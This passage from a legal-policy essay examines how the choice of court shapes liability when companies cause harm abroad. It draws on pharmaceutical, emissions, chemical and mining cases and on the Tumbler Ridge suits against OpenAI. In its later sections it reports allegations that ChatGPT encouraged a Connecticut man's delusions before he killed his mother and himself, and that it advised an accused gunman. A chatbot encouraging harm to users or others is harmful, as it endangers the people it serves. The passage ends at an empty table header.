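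A better test for AI would compare developers with one another. Researchers could calculate the average limit on damages that each company faces, weighted by where its users live, and see whether companies whose average falls spend less on safety or cause more harm per user. This would measure the average liability that the manufacturer responds to in Helland and colleagues' model. The test would need figures on each company's users by state and country, and it would work only if companies' users were spread across those places in noticeably different ways. Otherwise, a change in the law would affect all the large developers alike, and researchers would again have no comparison group.

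## What court records and past cross-border disasters show

If foreign victims regularly sued American companies in American courts, the companies' liability would depend heavily on American rules, even for harm abroad. Many lawyers and judges believe this already happens. The US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute has described a "tidal wave" of lawsuits about foreign disputes.

### Foreign claimants in American courts

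Whytock checked this belief against records of about 8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts since 1988. He counted cases with at least one foreign party that were in federal court because of the parties' citizenship, which is how most claims under state tort and contract law get there. Between 1988 and 2020 there were 100,356 such cases, or about 3,000 a year. They made up 1.3% of federal civil cases in an average year. American plaintiffs brought 58% of them. Foreign plaintiffs brought about 1,275 a year, and that number showed no upward trend.

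The total fell from 6,791 in 1988 to 4,242 in 1989, kept falling until the mid-2000s and then levelled off. The first drop probably happened partly because Congress raised the minimum value of these claims from $10,000 to $50,000 and began treating foreigners with permanent residence as citizens of the state where they lived. A few mass disputes caused later spikes. In 2000, foreign plaintiffs filed 790 asbestos claims against one American company in Texas. But the largest spike, around 2017, came mostly from Americans, who filed nearly 8,000 suits against the French drug company Sanofi over a cancer medicine.

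These figures count lawsuits rather than money or injured people, and a single suit can represent thousands of victims. Whytock did not study the size of awards because the federal data on them are unreliable.

Whytock's figures also exclude state courts, which is a serious gap for AI. A company sued in its own state's courts normally cannot move the case to federal court just because the plaintiff is foreign. If a Canadian sues OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco, the case may never enter the federal data. His figures are therefore strong evidence that foreign plaintiffs are not flooding federal courts, but weak evidence of how often foreigners sue Californian companies in California. The numbers could also be low because forum non conveniens, which lets judges send cases abroad, discourages foreigners from suing in the first place.

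### What happens after a case moves

In *Exorcising the Evil of Forum-Shopping* (1995), the law professors Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg compared federal cases that stayed in the court the plaintiff had chosen with cases that a judge transferred to another federal court. Plaintiffs won 58% of the cases that stayed and 29% of those that moved. A change in the law applied probably doesn't explain the difference, because the new court usually applies the law that the first court would have applied. Plaintiffs may instead have faced higher costs or less sympathetic juries.

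The transferred cases may also have been weaker from the start. A plaintiff with poor evidence has more reason to try an unusual court, and judges are more likely to transfer cases out of those courts. Steinberg (1997), in *Simplifying the Choice of Forum*, added that the comparison included default judgments, which plaintiffs win because the defendant never responds. Those defendants don't request transfers either, so these wins raise the success rate only among cases that stayed in the original court.

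If 30 of 100 untransferred cases end in default judgments and plaintiffs win 28 of the other 70, they win 58% overall but only 40% of the contested cases, much closer to the 29% they win after transfer. In *Simplifying the Choice of Forum: A Reply* (1997), Eisenberg and Clermont answered that their original article had already met this objection. They agreed with Steinberg on a more radical reform because they had come to think plaintiffs' initial choice of court was "a little too wide to be just".

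A dismissal for forum non conveniens changes a case more than a transfer does, because the claimant has to start again in another country, usually with new lawyers. In the 1980s, the law professor David Robertson asked American lawyers what had happened to cases dismissed this way. Fewer than 4% had reached trial abroad. Many claimants had given up or settled for much less than their lawyers thought the case was worth in the United States. The survey is old, and the lawyers had reason to exaggerate what they had lost, but it would have been much harder for them to exaggerate how few cases reached trial.

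### Vioxx

The New Jersey drug company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx in more than 80 countries. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a clinical trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 American claims, or nearly $100,000 each before lawyers' fees. Many claimants turned out not to qualify, so those who did received more. The settlement covered only people who lived in the United States or were injured there.

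British patients had also sued Merck in New Jersey. A judge there dismissed their claims in 2006 because England was a more suitable place to hear them, and an appeals court agreed. The patients then failed to get public funding for a case in England, where the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. Merck refused to extend the American settlement to them.

In Canada, Merck agreed in 2012 to pay at most C$37 million to settle Vioxx claims. This was less than 1% of the American settlement, although Canada has about a ninth of the population of the United States. In Australia, a court awarded Graeme Peterson about A$290,000 in 2010 for a heart attack. An appeals court overturned the award because he had not proved that Vioxx caused the heart attack, and a later settlement offered other Australians at most a few thousand dollars each.

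Canada's limit on damages for pain and suffering cannot explain so large a gap. It probably mattered more that American lawyers could sign up thousands of clients who paid nothing unless they won, demand Merck's internal documents and threaten years of jury trials. Merck won most of the trials, and a Texas appeals court threw out the $250 million verdict in 2008. But Merck had spent over $1 billion on its defence by the time it settled.

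Because the United States was both Merck's base and a large market, the American payments alone do not show whether Merck's legal exposure depended on where patients were harmed or where the company was based. The British claims are better evidence that it depended on where patients were harmed, because those patients could not use New Jersey's courts even though Merck was based there.

### Volkswagen

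Volkswagen, a German company, paid the most to car owners in the United States, which had fewer than 5% of the 11 million cars with its rigged emissions software. Bookman notes that a federal judge in California approved a $14.7 billion settlement in October 2016. Most owners could sell their cars back at the pre-scandal price or have them modified, and also received at least $5,100 in cash. In a 2020 settlement in Germany, about 240,000 owners kept their cars and received between €1,350 and €6,257. In 2022, about 91,000 owners in England and Wales shared £193 million, or roughly £2,100 each.

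The American owners had a stronger claim. Emissions limits in the United States were stricter, and the cars could not meet them without substantial changes. Federal regulators also negotiated alongside the owners' lawyers and could insist that Volkswagen take the cars off the road. European regulators accepted a cheap software update, and Volkswagen denied that it had broken European law. The payments therefore reflect differences in regulation as well as in tort law.

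The cars also harmed people who did not own them. Scientists estimated that excess pollution from the cars sold in the United States would cause about 60 early deaths there, and that excess pollution from those sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 across Europe. Part of the American settlement paid for cleaner vehicles, but the people who breathed the fumes received no damages on either continent, and they could not have proved whose exhaust had made them ill.

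### Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, a chemical company based in Connecticut, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. American lawyers soon filed about 145 suits in the United States. India passed a law giving its government the sole right to represent the victims, and the government then sued in New York, arguing that India's own courts could not handle the case adequately.

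A federal judge in New York disagreed and dismissed the case in 1986, on condition that Union Carbide accept the jurisdiction of India's courts. He noted that Indians had run the plant and that most witnesses and records were in India. He also thought that an American court imposing its standards there would be a form of imperialism. An appeals court largely upheld the decision.

India had demanded more than $3 billion. In 1989 its Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, which Indian officials eventually divided among more than 570,000 people. The average was about $800 per person before interest, although families of the dead received more than the injured. In 2023 the court refused to reopen the settlement to add more money.

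The dismissal probably lowered Union Carbide's exposure, but by how much is unclear. Before the dismissal, the American lawyers had tentatively agreed to settle for $350 million, which India rejected as too little. So an American court might not have produced a much larger total without a trial. The final settlement did little damage to the company, which reported earnings of $4.88 a share for 1988, after a Bhopal settlement charge of 43 cents a share.

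### The pesticide DBCP

Dow, Shell Oil and Occidental made DBCP, a pesticide that fruit companies such as Dole used on banana plantations in Latin America and elsewhere. In 1977, workers at an Occidental plant in California discovered that DBCP had made them sterile. Thousands of plantation workers later made the same claim and spent decades looking for a court that could make the companies pay.

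In 1990, the Texas Supreme Court let 82 Costa Ricans sue Dow and Shell in Texas because a state statute ruled out forum non conveniens for such claims. Justice Lloyd Doggett wrote that the companies' objection was "not convenience but connivance to avoid corporate accountability". The legislature restored the doctrine in 1993. In 1995, a federal judge in Houston dismissed claims by workers from twelve countries. In 1997, the three manufacturers settled with about 26,000 workers for $41.5 million, or about $1,600 each before lawyers' fees.

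Nicaragua tried to increase the companies' liability with a statute that took effect in 2001. It set minimum damages and treated sterility in an exposed worker as conclusive proof that DBCP had caused it. Nicaraguan courts awarded workers hundreds of millions of dollars, including $97 million to one group of 150, or nearly $650,000 each. But the companies kept few assets in Nicaragua. When the 150 workers tried to collect from Dole and Dow in Florida, a federal judge refused to enforce the judgment in 2009, finding that the Nicaraguan court had lacked jurisdiction and that the statute denied the companies a fair hearing. An appeals court upheld the refusal.

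Other Nicaraguans won a jury verdict against Dole and Dow in Los Angeles in 2007. The judge struck out $2.5 million in punitive damages because the injuries had occurred only in another country. In 2010 she set aside the rest of the verdict after finding that lawyers had recruited and coached people with false claims. The country where harm occurs can therefore set very high damages without raising a foreign company's exposure much, unless the company has assets there or its home courts will enforce the judgment.

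### Parent companies in English courts

English judges have been more willing to hear claims about harm abroad. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine had polluted their water. They sued the mine's Zambian operator and its London-based parent, Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court thought Zambia was the natural place for the case but let it continue in England, because in Zambia the villagers probably could not find the money and experienced lawyers they needed. Vedanta settled in 2021 for an undisclosed sum.

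In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the same court allowed more than 40,000 Nigerians to pursue Shell's British parent company over oil spills from a subsidiary's pipelines. The full trial is due in 2027. Earlier claimants from the Nigerian town of Bodo also sued in London and settled with the subsidiary in 2015 for £55 million. About 15,600 people received roughly £2,200 each, and the rest went to the community.

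The largest of these cases concerns the Fundão dam in Brazil, which collapsed in November 2015, killing 19 people and sending more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste down the River Doce to the Atlantic. Samarco, a joint venture between the Brazilian company Vale and a subsidiary of the mining group BHP, owned and operated the dam. More than 600,000 Brazilian people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP in England, where BHP then had one of its two main stock market listings.

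A judge threw the case out in 2020 because he thought Brazil was the right place for it. The Court of Appeal restored it in 2022, and the law firm King & Spalding says the judges concluded that the practical realities of suing in Brazil would stifle access to justice. In November 2025, the High Court found BHP liable. Both sides had agreed that Brazilian law applied, so the court applied Brazil's strict liability rule, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*. The judge also found BHP at fault. She called it imprudent to keep raising the dam without a proper written analysis of its stability, the Law Gazette reported.

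The Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal in May (*Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, 2026). According to BHP's *UK Group Action*, the next trial, on types of loss and how to measure them, is due between April 2027 and March 2028. Individual claimants will then have to prove their losses, so the first awards may come more than twelve years after the collapse.

Meanwhile, the claimants' side has split. Two investment firms that financed the case came to back rival legal teams, according to De Paoli and Trivedi (2026) in *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*. A committee representing the claimants dismissed Pogust Goodhead, the law firm that had brought the case, and chose another. The High Court annulled the change, but in November 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the committee to challenge that decision, as Parreiras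 (2026) reports in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos*. BHP says the dispute has disrupted preparations for the trial, according to Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says*.

BHP, Vale and Samarco have paid compensation in Brazil. BHP said in an investor filing that more than 610,000 people had received about $6.3 billion, an average of roughly $10,300 each. About 240,000 of the English claimants accepted such payments and gave up their claims, and the English court has upheld those agreements. The claim for £36 billion, an amount no court has accepted, averages about £60,000 per original claimant, but those claimants include towns and companies with much larger losses than most individuals.

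The English case may have increased what victims received in Brazil. Brazil's Supreme Court approved a new compensation agreement in November 2024, a month after the English trial began, and the programme made more than 303,000 payments in its first 14 months. But Brazilian authorities had been negotiating with the companies for years, so the timing is only weak evidence.

The case also shows how much money claimants may need to sue a company in another country. By the end of the first trial, the two sides had spent more than £300 million, or about £500 per claimant. Investors will finance such a case when hundreds of thousands of people have claims against one solvent company. A single patient with a $10 million injury caused by an AI system would need a much cheaper case.

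### Barrick in Canada

Tanzanian villagers had less success in Canada. They sued Barrick, a Canadian mining company that indirectly owns 84% of the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. They said police guarding the mine had injured or killed local people in 20 incidents between 2021 and 2023. They argued that Barrick was responsible because it set and monitored the mine's security and human rights policies. Barrick replied that the police acted independently.

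In *Matiko John v. Barrick Gold Corporation* (2026), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld a permanent stay, which stops the case in Ontario. Barrick has an office in Toronto and accepted on appeal that Ontario's courts had jurisdiction. But nearly all the witnesses were in Tanzania, and an Ontario court could not have compelled them to testify. The judges also accepted evidence from a former chief justice of Tanzania that the country's courts were fair and capable. They upheld the stay even though claimants in Tanzania would have less access to Barrick's documents and could not hire lawyers for a share of the winnings.

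A similar lack of funding helped the Zambian villagers keep their case against Vedanta in England. But the Ontario judges relied on evidence that Tanzanian legal aid groups could help the claimants. One claimant, Elizabeth Matiko Irondo, said in a statement published by MiningWatch Canada that those groups had almost no resources and that she could not pay a lawyer. The claimants have asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal, according to Rights Action's *Immunity from liability for Canadian corporate giant Barrick Mining*.

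Canadian courts sometimes allow such claims. In 2017, judges in British Columbia let Guatemalans sue the mining company Tahoe Resources there. Cinar and Nichini (2026), in *Forum non conveniens limits Canadian venue in transnational disputes*, explain that the Ontario judges treated that case as different because they saw no convincing evidence of systemic corruption in Tanzania's courts.

A company's structure can matter as much as the doctrine. Other Tanzanians had sued in London over earlier violence at the same mine, which then belonged to a London-listed subsidiary of Barrick. The subsidiary settled in 2015. Barrick bought out the subsidiary's other shareholders in 2019, before the incidents in the Ontario case.

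### Comparing the payments

The table shows where each group of victims' claims ended up and what the victims received. The averages are rough and the injuries differ greatly, so the amounts don't measure how well each legal system treats the same harm.

| Victims | Firm's base | Place of harm | Court | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx: American patients | US | US | US | About $100,000 |
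| Vioxx: British patients | US | UK | New Jersey declined | Nothing from the US settlement |
| Volkswagen: American owners | Germany | US | US | Usually $5,100 or more, plus a buyback or repair |
| Volkswagen: German owners | Germany | Germany | Germany | €1,350 to €6,257 |
| Bhopal | US | India | New York declined; settled in India | About $800 |
| DBCP: 1997 settlement | US | Twelve countries | Federal court in Texas declined; settled later | About $1,600 |
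| Vedanta | UK | Zambia | England | Undisclosed |
| Shell (*Okpabi*) | UK and Netherlands | Nigeria | England | None yet |
| BHP | UK and Australia | Brazil | England, plus schemes in Brazil | About $10,300 in Brazil; none yet in England |
| Barrick | Canada | Tanzania | Ontario declined | None yet |

Compensation mostly varied with where the harm occurred. Volkswagen paid Americans more than it paid people in its home country, and Merck paid Britons nothing under a settlement that gave large sums to Americans. None of the foreign groups in the table has so far received what the firm's home courts would typically award local victims.

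Where a firm was based affected whether victims could get a hearing at all. Suing in England gave Zambians, Nigerians and Brazilians access to lawyers and funding that they probably could not have found at home. It did not entitle the Brazilians suing BHP to damages under English law, because Brazilian law governs their claim.

That route may also have become less certain. When the villagers sued Vedanta, European rules prevented English judges from refusing to hear a claim against an English company because another country's courts were more suitable. Since Brexit, judges have been able to refuse on that ground.

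These are famous disputes, and companies settle many smaller ones privately, so the table cannot show how often foreign victims succeed. Some AI cases may be easier to keep in a home court than the Bhopal and Barrick claims, in which the judges gave heavy weight to the fact that witnesses and evidence were abroad.

### Whether companies became safer

There is much less evidence on whether these payments made companies more careful. Merck took Vioxx off the market everywhere, which protected patients in countries where it never paid damages. But the withdrawal came three years before the American settlement, and Merck attributed it to clinical trial results. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, since a company that keeps selling a drug after a trial links it to harm invites punitive damages. The public record is not enough to separate that fear from concern about patients, reputation or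 how regulators would react.

Volkswagen bought back or modified cars in the United States but mostly just updated the software of cars in Europe. American enforcement was expensive enough to change what the company did for American owners, but it did not get European owners the same remedy.

American restrictions on the pesticide DBCP did not protect people in other countries. California banned it in 1977, soon after factory workers' sterility became known, and federal regulators suspended most uses nationwide in 1979. Dow stopped supplying it in 1977, but Dole's subsidiary Standard Fruit still wanted it for its plantations abroad and threatened to sue Dow for breach of contract. Dow resumed shipments after Standard Fruit promised to cover any liability. An AI developer could similarly remove a dangerous feature for American users while continuing to supply it to a foreign business that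 agreed to pay any claims.

Large payments after an accident do not guarantee that a company will prevent another. Vale was already paying for the damage from the Fundão collapse when another of its dams failed in January 2019, at Brumadinho in the same Brazilian state, and killed 270 people. The second disaster does not prove that the payments had no effect, because Vale might have taken even less care without them. Brazil then banned dams built by the method used at Brumadinho, and investors, mining companies and the United Nations Environment Programme agreed on an international safety standard in 2020. After Bhopal, too, the clearest change was a new law, passed by the US Congress in 1986, which required companies to tell nearby communities and emergency services about hazardous chemicals at their plants.

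Suits against parent companies could also make some of them supervise their subsidiaries less. The UK Supreme Court thought Vedanta might owe the Zambian villagers a duty of care partly because it had published environmental standards for the whole group and said it oversaw how subsidiaries applied them. A parent could respond by supervising its mines better, or by publishing less and leaving safety to local managers. *Mariana dam collapse group action* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, recommends clear oversight and better risk management, but this advice is not evidence that companies have followed it. An AI developer that supplies its model to a company abroad would face a similar choice, since close monitoring could prevent injuries but also help victims argue that the developer was responsible for them.

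## The AI lawsuits in which the place of trial is disputed

Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases. The judge's decision could make a very large difference to how much some families recover in damages.

### The shooting and the banned account

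On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people, and shot herself.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. OpenAI staff reviewed the account and closed it in June 2025 but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The shooter had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company has since changed its rules, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report an account like the first one.

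The plaintiffs describe the review differently. They say two employees who examined the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders refused. In some of the later complaints, the plaintiffs blame the department responsible for public relations and policy. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claims about that department false (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has yet tested either version of events.

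### From British Columbia to California

The first lawsuit was filed where the harm occurred. Maya Gebala, aged 12, was shot three times and survived with a catastrophic brain injury, and her family sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court on 9 March, according to The Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). They accused the company of releasing ChatGPT without enough safety testing and of failing to report the shooter. They soon withdrew the case.

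On 29 April, the Gebalas and six other families or victims filed separate suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the federal court in San Francisco. The American law firm Edelson PC and a Vancouver firm represent them. Edelson PC (2026) lists claims for negligence, wrongful death, product liability, unfair business practices, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

The Vancouver firm openly cited Canada's limit on damages for pain and suffering and its small punitive awards as reasons to sue in California. According to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit*, the firm also said that the murdered children's estates could not claim damages in British Columbia and that in most cases their relatives would recover nothing. John Rice, a partner at the firm, told Mach that he expects Canadians harmed by American companies to sue in the United States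 whenever they can, unless Canadian law changes.

Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in the same court on 2 September. That brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

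The province then filed its own suit in San Francisco. Attorney General Niki Sharma announced it on 21 September and said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. When reporters asked why the province had not sued at home, she replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the shooter (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Any money the province wins would go to the community, including towards a new school.

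By mid-November, the shooting had led to 41 suits, including one by the local school district. That is about 3% of the average number of federal cases foreign plaintiffs brought each year in Whytock's data.

### The arguments for each court

OpenAI asked the judge on 2 September to dismiss the existing cases under forum non conveniens, so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. It filed dozens of similar motions later that month. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's main practical argument, which is that the police officers, mental health workers and school officials who knew the shooter are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel them to testify. OpenAI also argued that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. *OpenAI asks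 U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the province's interest in these questions outweighed California's interest in regulating local companies.

The plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account worked in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families' damages to little more than funeral costs (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

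Under the test in *Piper*, the judge first asks whether another court could hear the dispute. British Columbia's courts probably could. Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) describes two recent cases, involving Airbnb and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, in which the province's Court of Appeal confirmed that British Columbia's law and courts can reach foreign companies that do business there online. To get the case dismissed, OpenAI would also normally have to promise to accept the jurisdiction of British Columbia's courts.

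Under *Piper*, a smaller award is still a remedy, which weakens the argument based on British Columbia's low damages. Gebala could recover the full cost of her care and her lost earnings there, so she could not easily argue that she had no remedy. Parents whose child died have a stronger argument. The Scottish relatives in *Piper* could claim for the loss of the dead person's society, but these parents may be able to claim only expenses. They could argue that this is close to no remedy, though a judge might disagree.

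The location of the evidence depends on what the two sides dispute. If they mainly argue about what OpenAI knew and why it stayed silent, most of the witnesses and documents are in California. But the plaintiffs also have to prove that a warning would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI could respond that the police might not have acted, or that they lacked grounds to take away guns, and it would need Canadian witnesses to support this. In *Piper*, similar difficulties with foreign witnesses and other possible defendants helped the manufacturers.

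The province's own lawsuit makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on British Columbia's interest in a local trial, because the province's government has chosen to sue in California. The province can also voluntarily bring its own records and employees to San Francisco. It has less control over the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), a federal force that polices much of the province.

No ruling on the forum motion had appeared by 5 December 2026. On 3 December, the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered OpenAI to release the shooter's chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the RCMP investigation and British Columbia's privacy law to justify secrecy, but the judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for it and that the province opposed it. These details come from The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler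 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The sealing order gives the plaintiffs some reason to hope that Judge Corley won't move the cases. She called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter a central issue, and OpenAI already holds the record of those responses. She also gave little weight to Canadian interests that no Canadian body had asserted. But the test for sealing documents differs from the test for moving a case, so the order is only weak evidence of how she will decide.

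### Duty to warn and free speech

OpenAI has also asked the judge to reject the claims themselves. It mainly argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. People are not usually liable in negligence for failing to stop someone else's crime, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

In a filing on 29 October, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued that OpenAI had such a relationship with the shooter. He relied on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. Some users, including the shooter, treated ChatGPT as a therapist, so Stacey argued that OpenAI should have a similar duty. On 18 November, OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT was a licensed psychotherapist.

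A therapist knows the patient and can judge how serious a threat is, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and most of their violent conversations are probably fiction or idle talk. A duty to warn could lead OpenAI to report many harmless people, and O'Leary's letter cites users' privacy as a reason for caution. But the plaintiffs' case concerns an account that OpenAI's staff had already examined and closed, so the court could recognise a duty in that situation without requiring the company to investigate every user.

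OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. This argument seems more relevant to claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because a decision not to call the police is not obviously part of a conversation with a chatbot.

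When the families moved their cases to California, they accepted the risk of a free speech defense. A court in British Columbia would not apply the First Amendment, though it would still have to decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care. If OpenAI won in San Francisco on either free speech or duty of care, the families probably could not sue again in Canada, because courts generally don't let people bring a claim they have already lost. If the judge instead sends the cases to British Columbia, the families can start again there.

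### What one family might recover

The choice of court affects a family's damages differently depending on the type of loss. The estimate below uses the awards from the earlier comparison of damages and covers two cases, a child's death and a child's permanent brain injury. All amounts are in US dollars.

The estimate also assumes that:

- there is a 50% chance that the Californian judge keeps the case
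- if she does, there is a 50% chance that she applies Californian law to the damages rather than British Columbia's
- the family has a 40% chance of proving liability in either court
- a family whose case the judge dismisses on forum grounds sues again in British Columbia
- no court awards punitive damages.

| | Parents of a child who died | Child with a brain injury |
|---|---|---|
| Award under British Columbia's law | $20,000 | $4.34m |
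| Award under California's law | $6.02m | $10m |
| Expected recovery if the family sues only in British Columbia | $8,000 | $1.74m |
| Expected recovery if the family sues first in California | $608,000 | $2.30m |

On these assumptions, suing first in California increases the injured child's expected recovery by about a third and multiplies the bereaved parents' by 76. All of the gain comes from the one-in-four chance that the judge both keeps the case and applies Californian damages law. In practice, even if she applied British Columbia's damages law, the families might still gain from access to OpenAI's internal documents and from the pressure of an American jury trial.

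It is uncertain which law she would choose. The families could cite *Hurtado*, in which California's highest court refused to let Californian defendants benefit from Mexico's limit on damages. OpenAI could cite *McCann*, in which the same court gave priority to the state where the harmful events took place. The families' point that the review happened in California helps them on choice of law as well as on forum.

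The free speech and duty arguments could change which court is better for the injured child's family. If the judge keeps the case and damages law is still uncertain, the family would need a better than 24% chance of winning in California to do better there than in British Columbia. The bereaved parents would do better in California even with a 1% chance, because they could recover so little in British Columbia.

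Punitive damages could widen the gap further. Canada's record punitive award, C$1.5 million, is worth only about US$1.1 million. When the first seven suits were filed, the families' American lawyer, Jay Edelson, said they would probably seek more than $1 billion in total, an average of more than $140 million per suit. That looks high as a forecast of what they will win. If a jury awarded the injured child $10 million in compensation and nine times as much in punitive damages, about the most the U.S. Supreme Court usually allows, the total would be $100 million.

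These differences affect how much it is worth a company spending to prevent such a death. Suppose OpenAI could pay $300,000 a year for a team that reviews threats in Canada, and the team would prevent one child's death a year. If the parents could sue only in British Columbia, the team would save the company an expected $8,000 in damages. If they could try California first, the team would save it an expected $608,000, which is more than the team costs. A one-in-four chance of Californian damages can therefore change a decision about safety.

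### Two Canadian copyright cases

OpenAI took the opposite position in a Canadian copyright case, arguing that an American court should hear it. A group of news organisations, including The Globe and Mail, CBC/Radio-Canada and the owner of the Toronto Star, had sued the company in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT.

On 7 November 2025, the Ontario Superior Court found that it had jurisdiction over six OpenAI companies and could hear claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, as Wolanski and Taillieu explain in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*. The court dropped four other OpenAI companies from the case and decided that the United States was not a clearly more appropriate place for the dispute. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press's *Court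 allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

OpenAI's two positions are legally consistent, because the best place for a trial depends on the claims and the evidence. But both would probably reduce what it has to pay. American copyright law has a broad exception for fair use, which some judges have applied to AI training, and British Columbia's law limits damages for injuries and deaths.

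The Ontario judge did not decide whether Canadian copyright law covers copying done in the United States. Eleven days after the appeal ruling, Canada's Federal Court decided a similar point in Meta's favour. On 24 November it struck out *Clare v. Meta*, a class action by four authors over the use of books to train Meta's Llama models, because the copying and training had taken place in the United States (Entangled Text, *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit*, 2026). Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

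The two decisions are compatible. The Ontario courts ruled on whether they had the power to hear a case against OpenAI, while the Federal Court ruled on whether Canadian copyright law applied to what Meta had done. A country's courts can therefore have the power to hear a case against an AI developer even if one of that country's laws does not apply to what the developer did.

Neither decision is much of a guide to injury cases. Copyright law covers particular acts, such as copying, so a court has to ask where the act took place. Negligence requires an injury, and Canadian courts generally treat negligence as occurring where the victim is injured. If courts located negligence wherever a company trained its model, people in Canada could rarely use Canadian law against a Californian developer. The copyright cases do show that a lot can depend on which event a court treats as decisive. The parties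 in the Tumbler Ridge cases also disagree about this, with OpenAI emphasising the shooting and the plaintiffs emphasising the decision in California not to make a report.

### Other injury suits across borders and state lines

Before the September filings, Bond counted more than 30 other lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to people. Most concern ChatGPT. Several plaintiffs from outside California have sued there, but others have sued where they live.

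Kristie Carrier, the Canadian mother mentioned in the first section, sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court over the death of her daughter Alice. Her complaint, *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims for strict product liability and negligence. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, sued in California in November 2025, saying ChatGPT had driven him into a mental health crisis. At the same time, families from Texas, Georgia, Florida and Oregon sued OpenAI in California's state courts over four deaths.

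Carrier may find it easier than the Tumbler Ridge families to stay in California. State judges presume that a company's home state is a convenient place to sue it, while federal judges give less weight to a foreigner's choice of court. Her case also depends heavily on her daughter Alice's conversations with ChatGPT, and there is no police force or school to blame. But the presumption did not keep the Scandinavian families' cases in California in *Stangvik*, and Alice's doctors and medical records may be in Canada.

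Some American families have sued in California over deaths elsewhere. Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court there after his son Jonathan, who had been talking with the chatbot Gemini, died in Florida. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in the federal court in San Francisco. In April 2026, a judge let the federal suit continue, doubting that the state case would resolve it, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). That ruling concerned two courts in the same state, so it doesn't help predict whether a judge would send a case to Connecticut.

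Other plaintiffs have sued where the harm happened. In *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, a woman wounded in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University chose the federal court in Tallahassee, where the university is. The accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* was filed in the same court. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI under Florida's consumer protection statute and common law, whereas British Columbia's government sued in California. The legal organisation Tech Justice Law lists a suit against Character Technologies, another Californian chatbot company, in a federal court in Texas.

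The difference between the two school shooting cases fits the idea that damages drive the choice of court. Florida does not generally cap damages for pain and suffering, so Askins had less to gain from suing in California than Gebala did. But lawyers' habits could also explain much of the pattern. Edelson PC represents the Tumbler Ridge families, the Gavalas family and the Connecticut mother's estate, and it sued in California each time. It also represents the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, whose case is in San Francisco's state court, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the Raine case, the harm occurred in the AI developer's home state, so there is little to dispute about the place of trial.

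| Case | Place of harm | Court chosen | Developer's position on forum | Result by 5 December 2026 |
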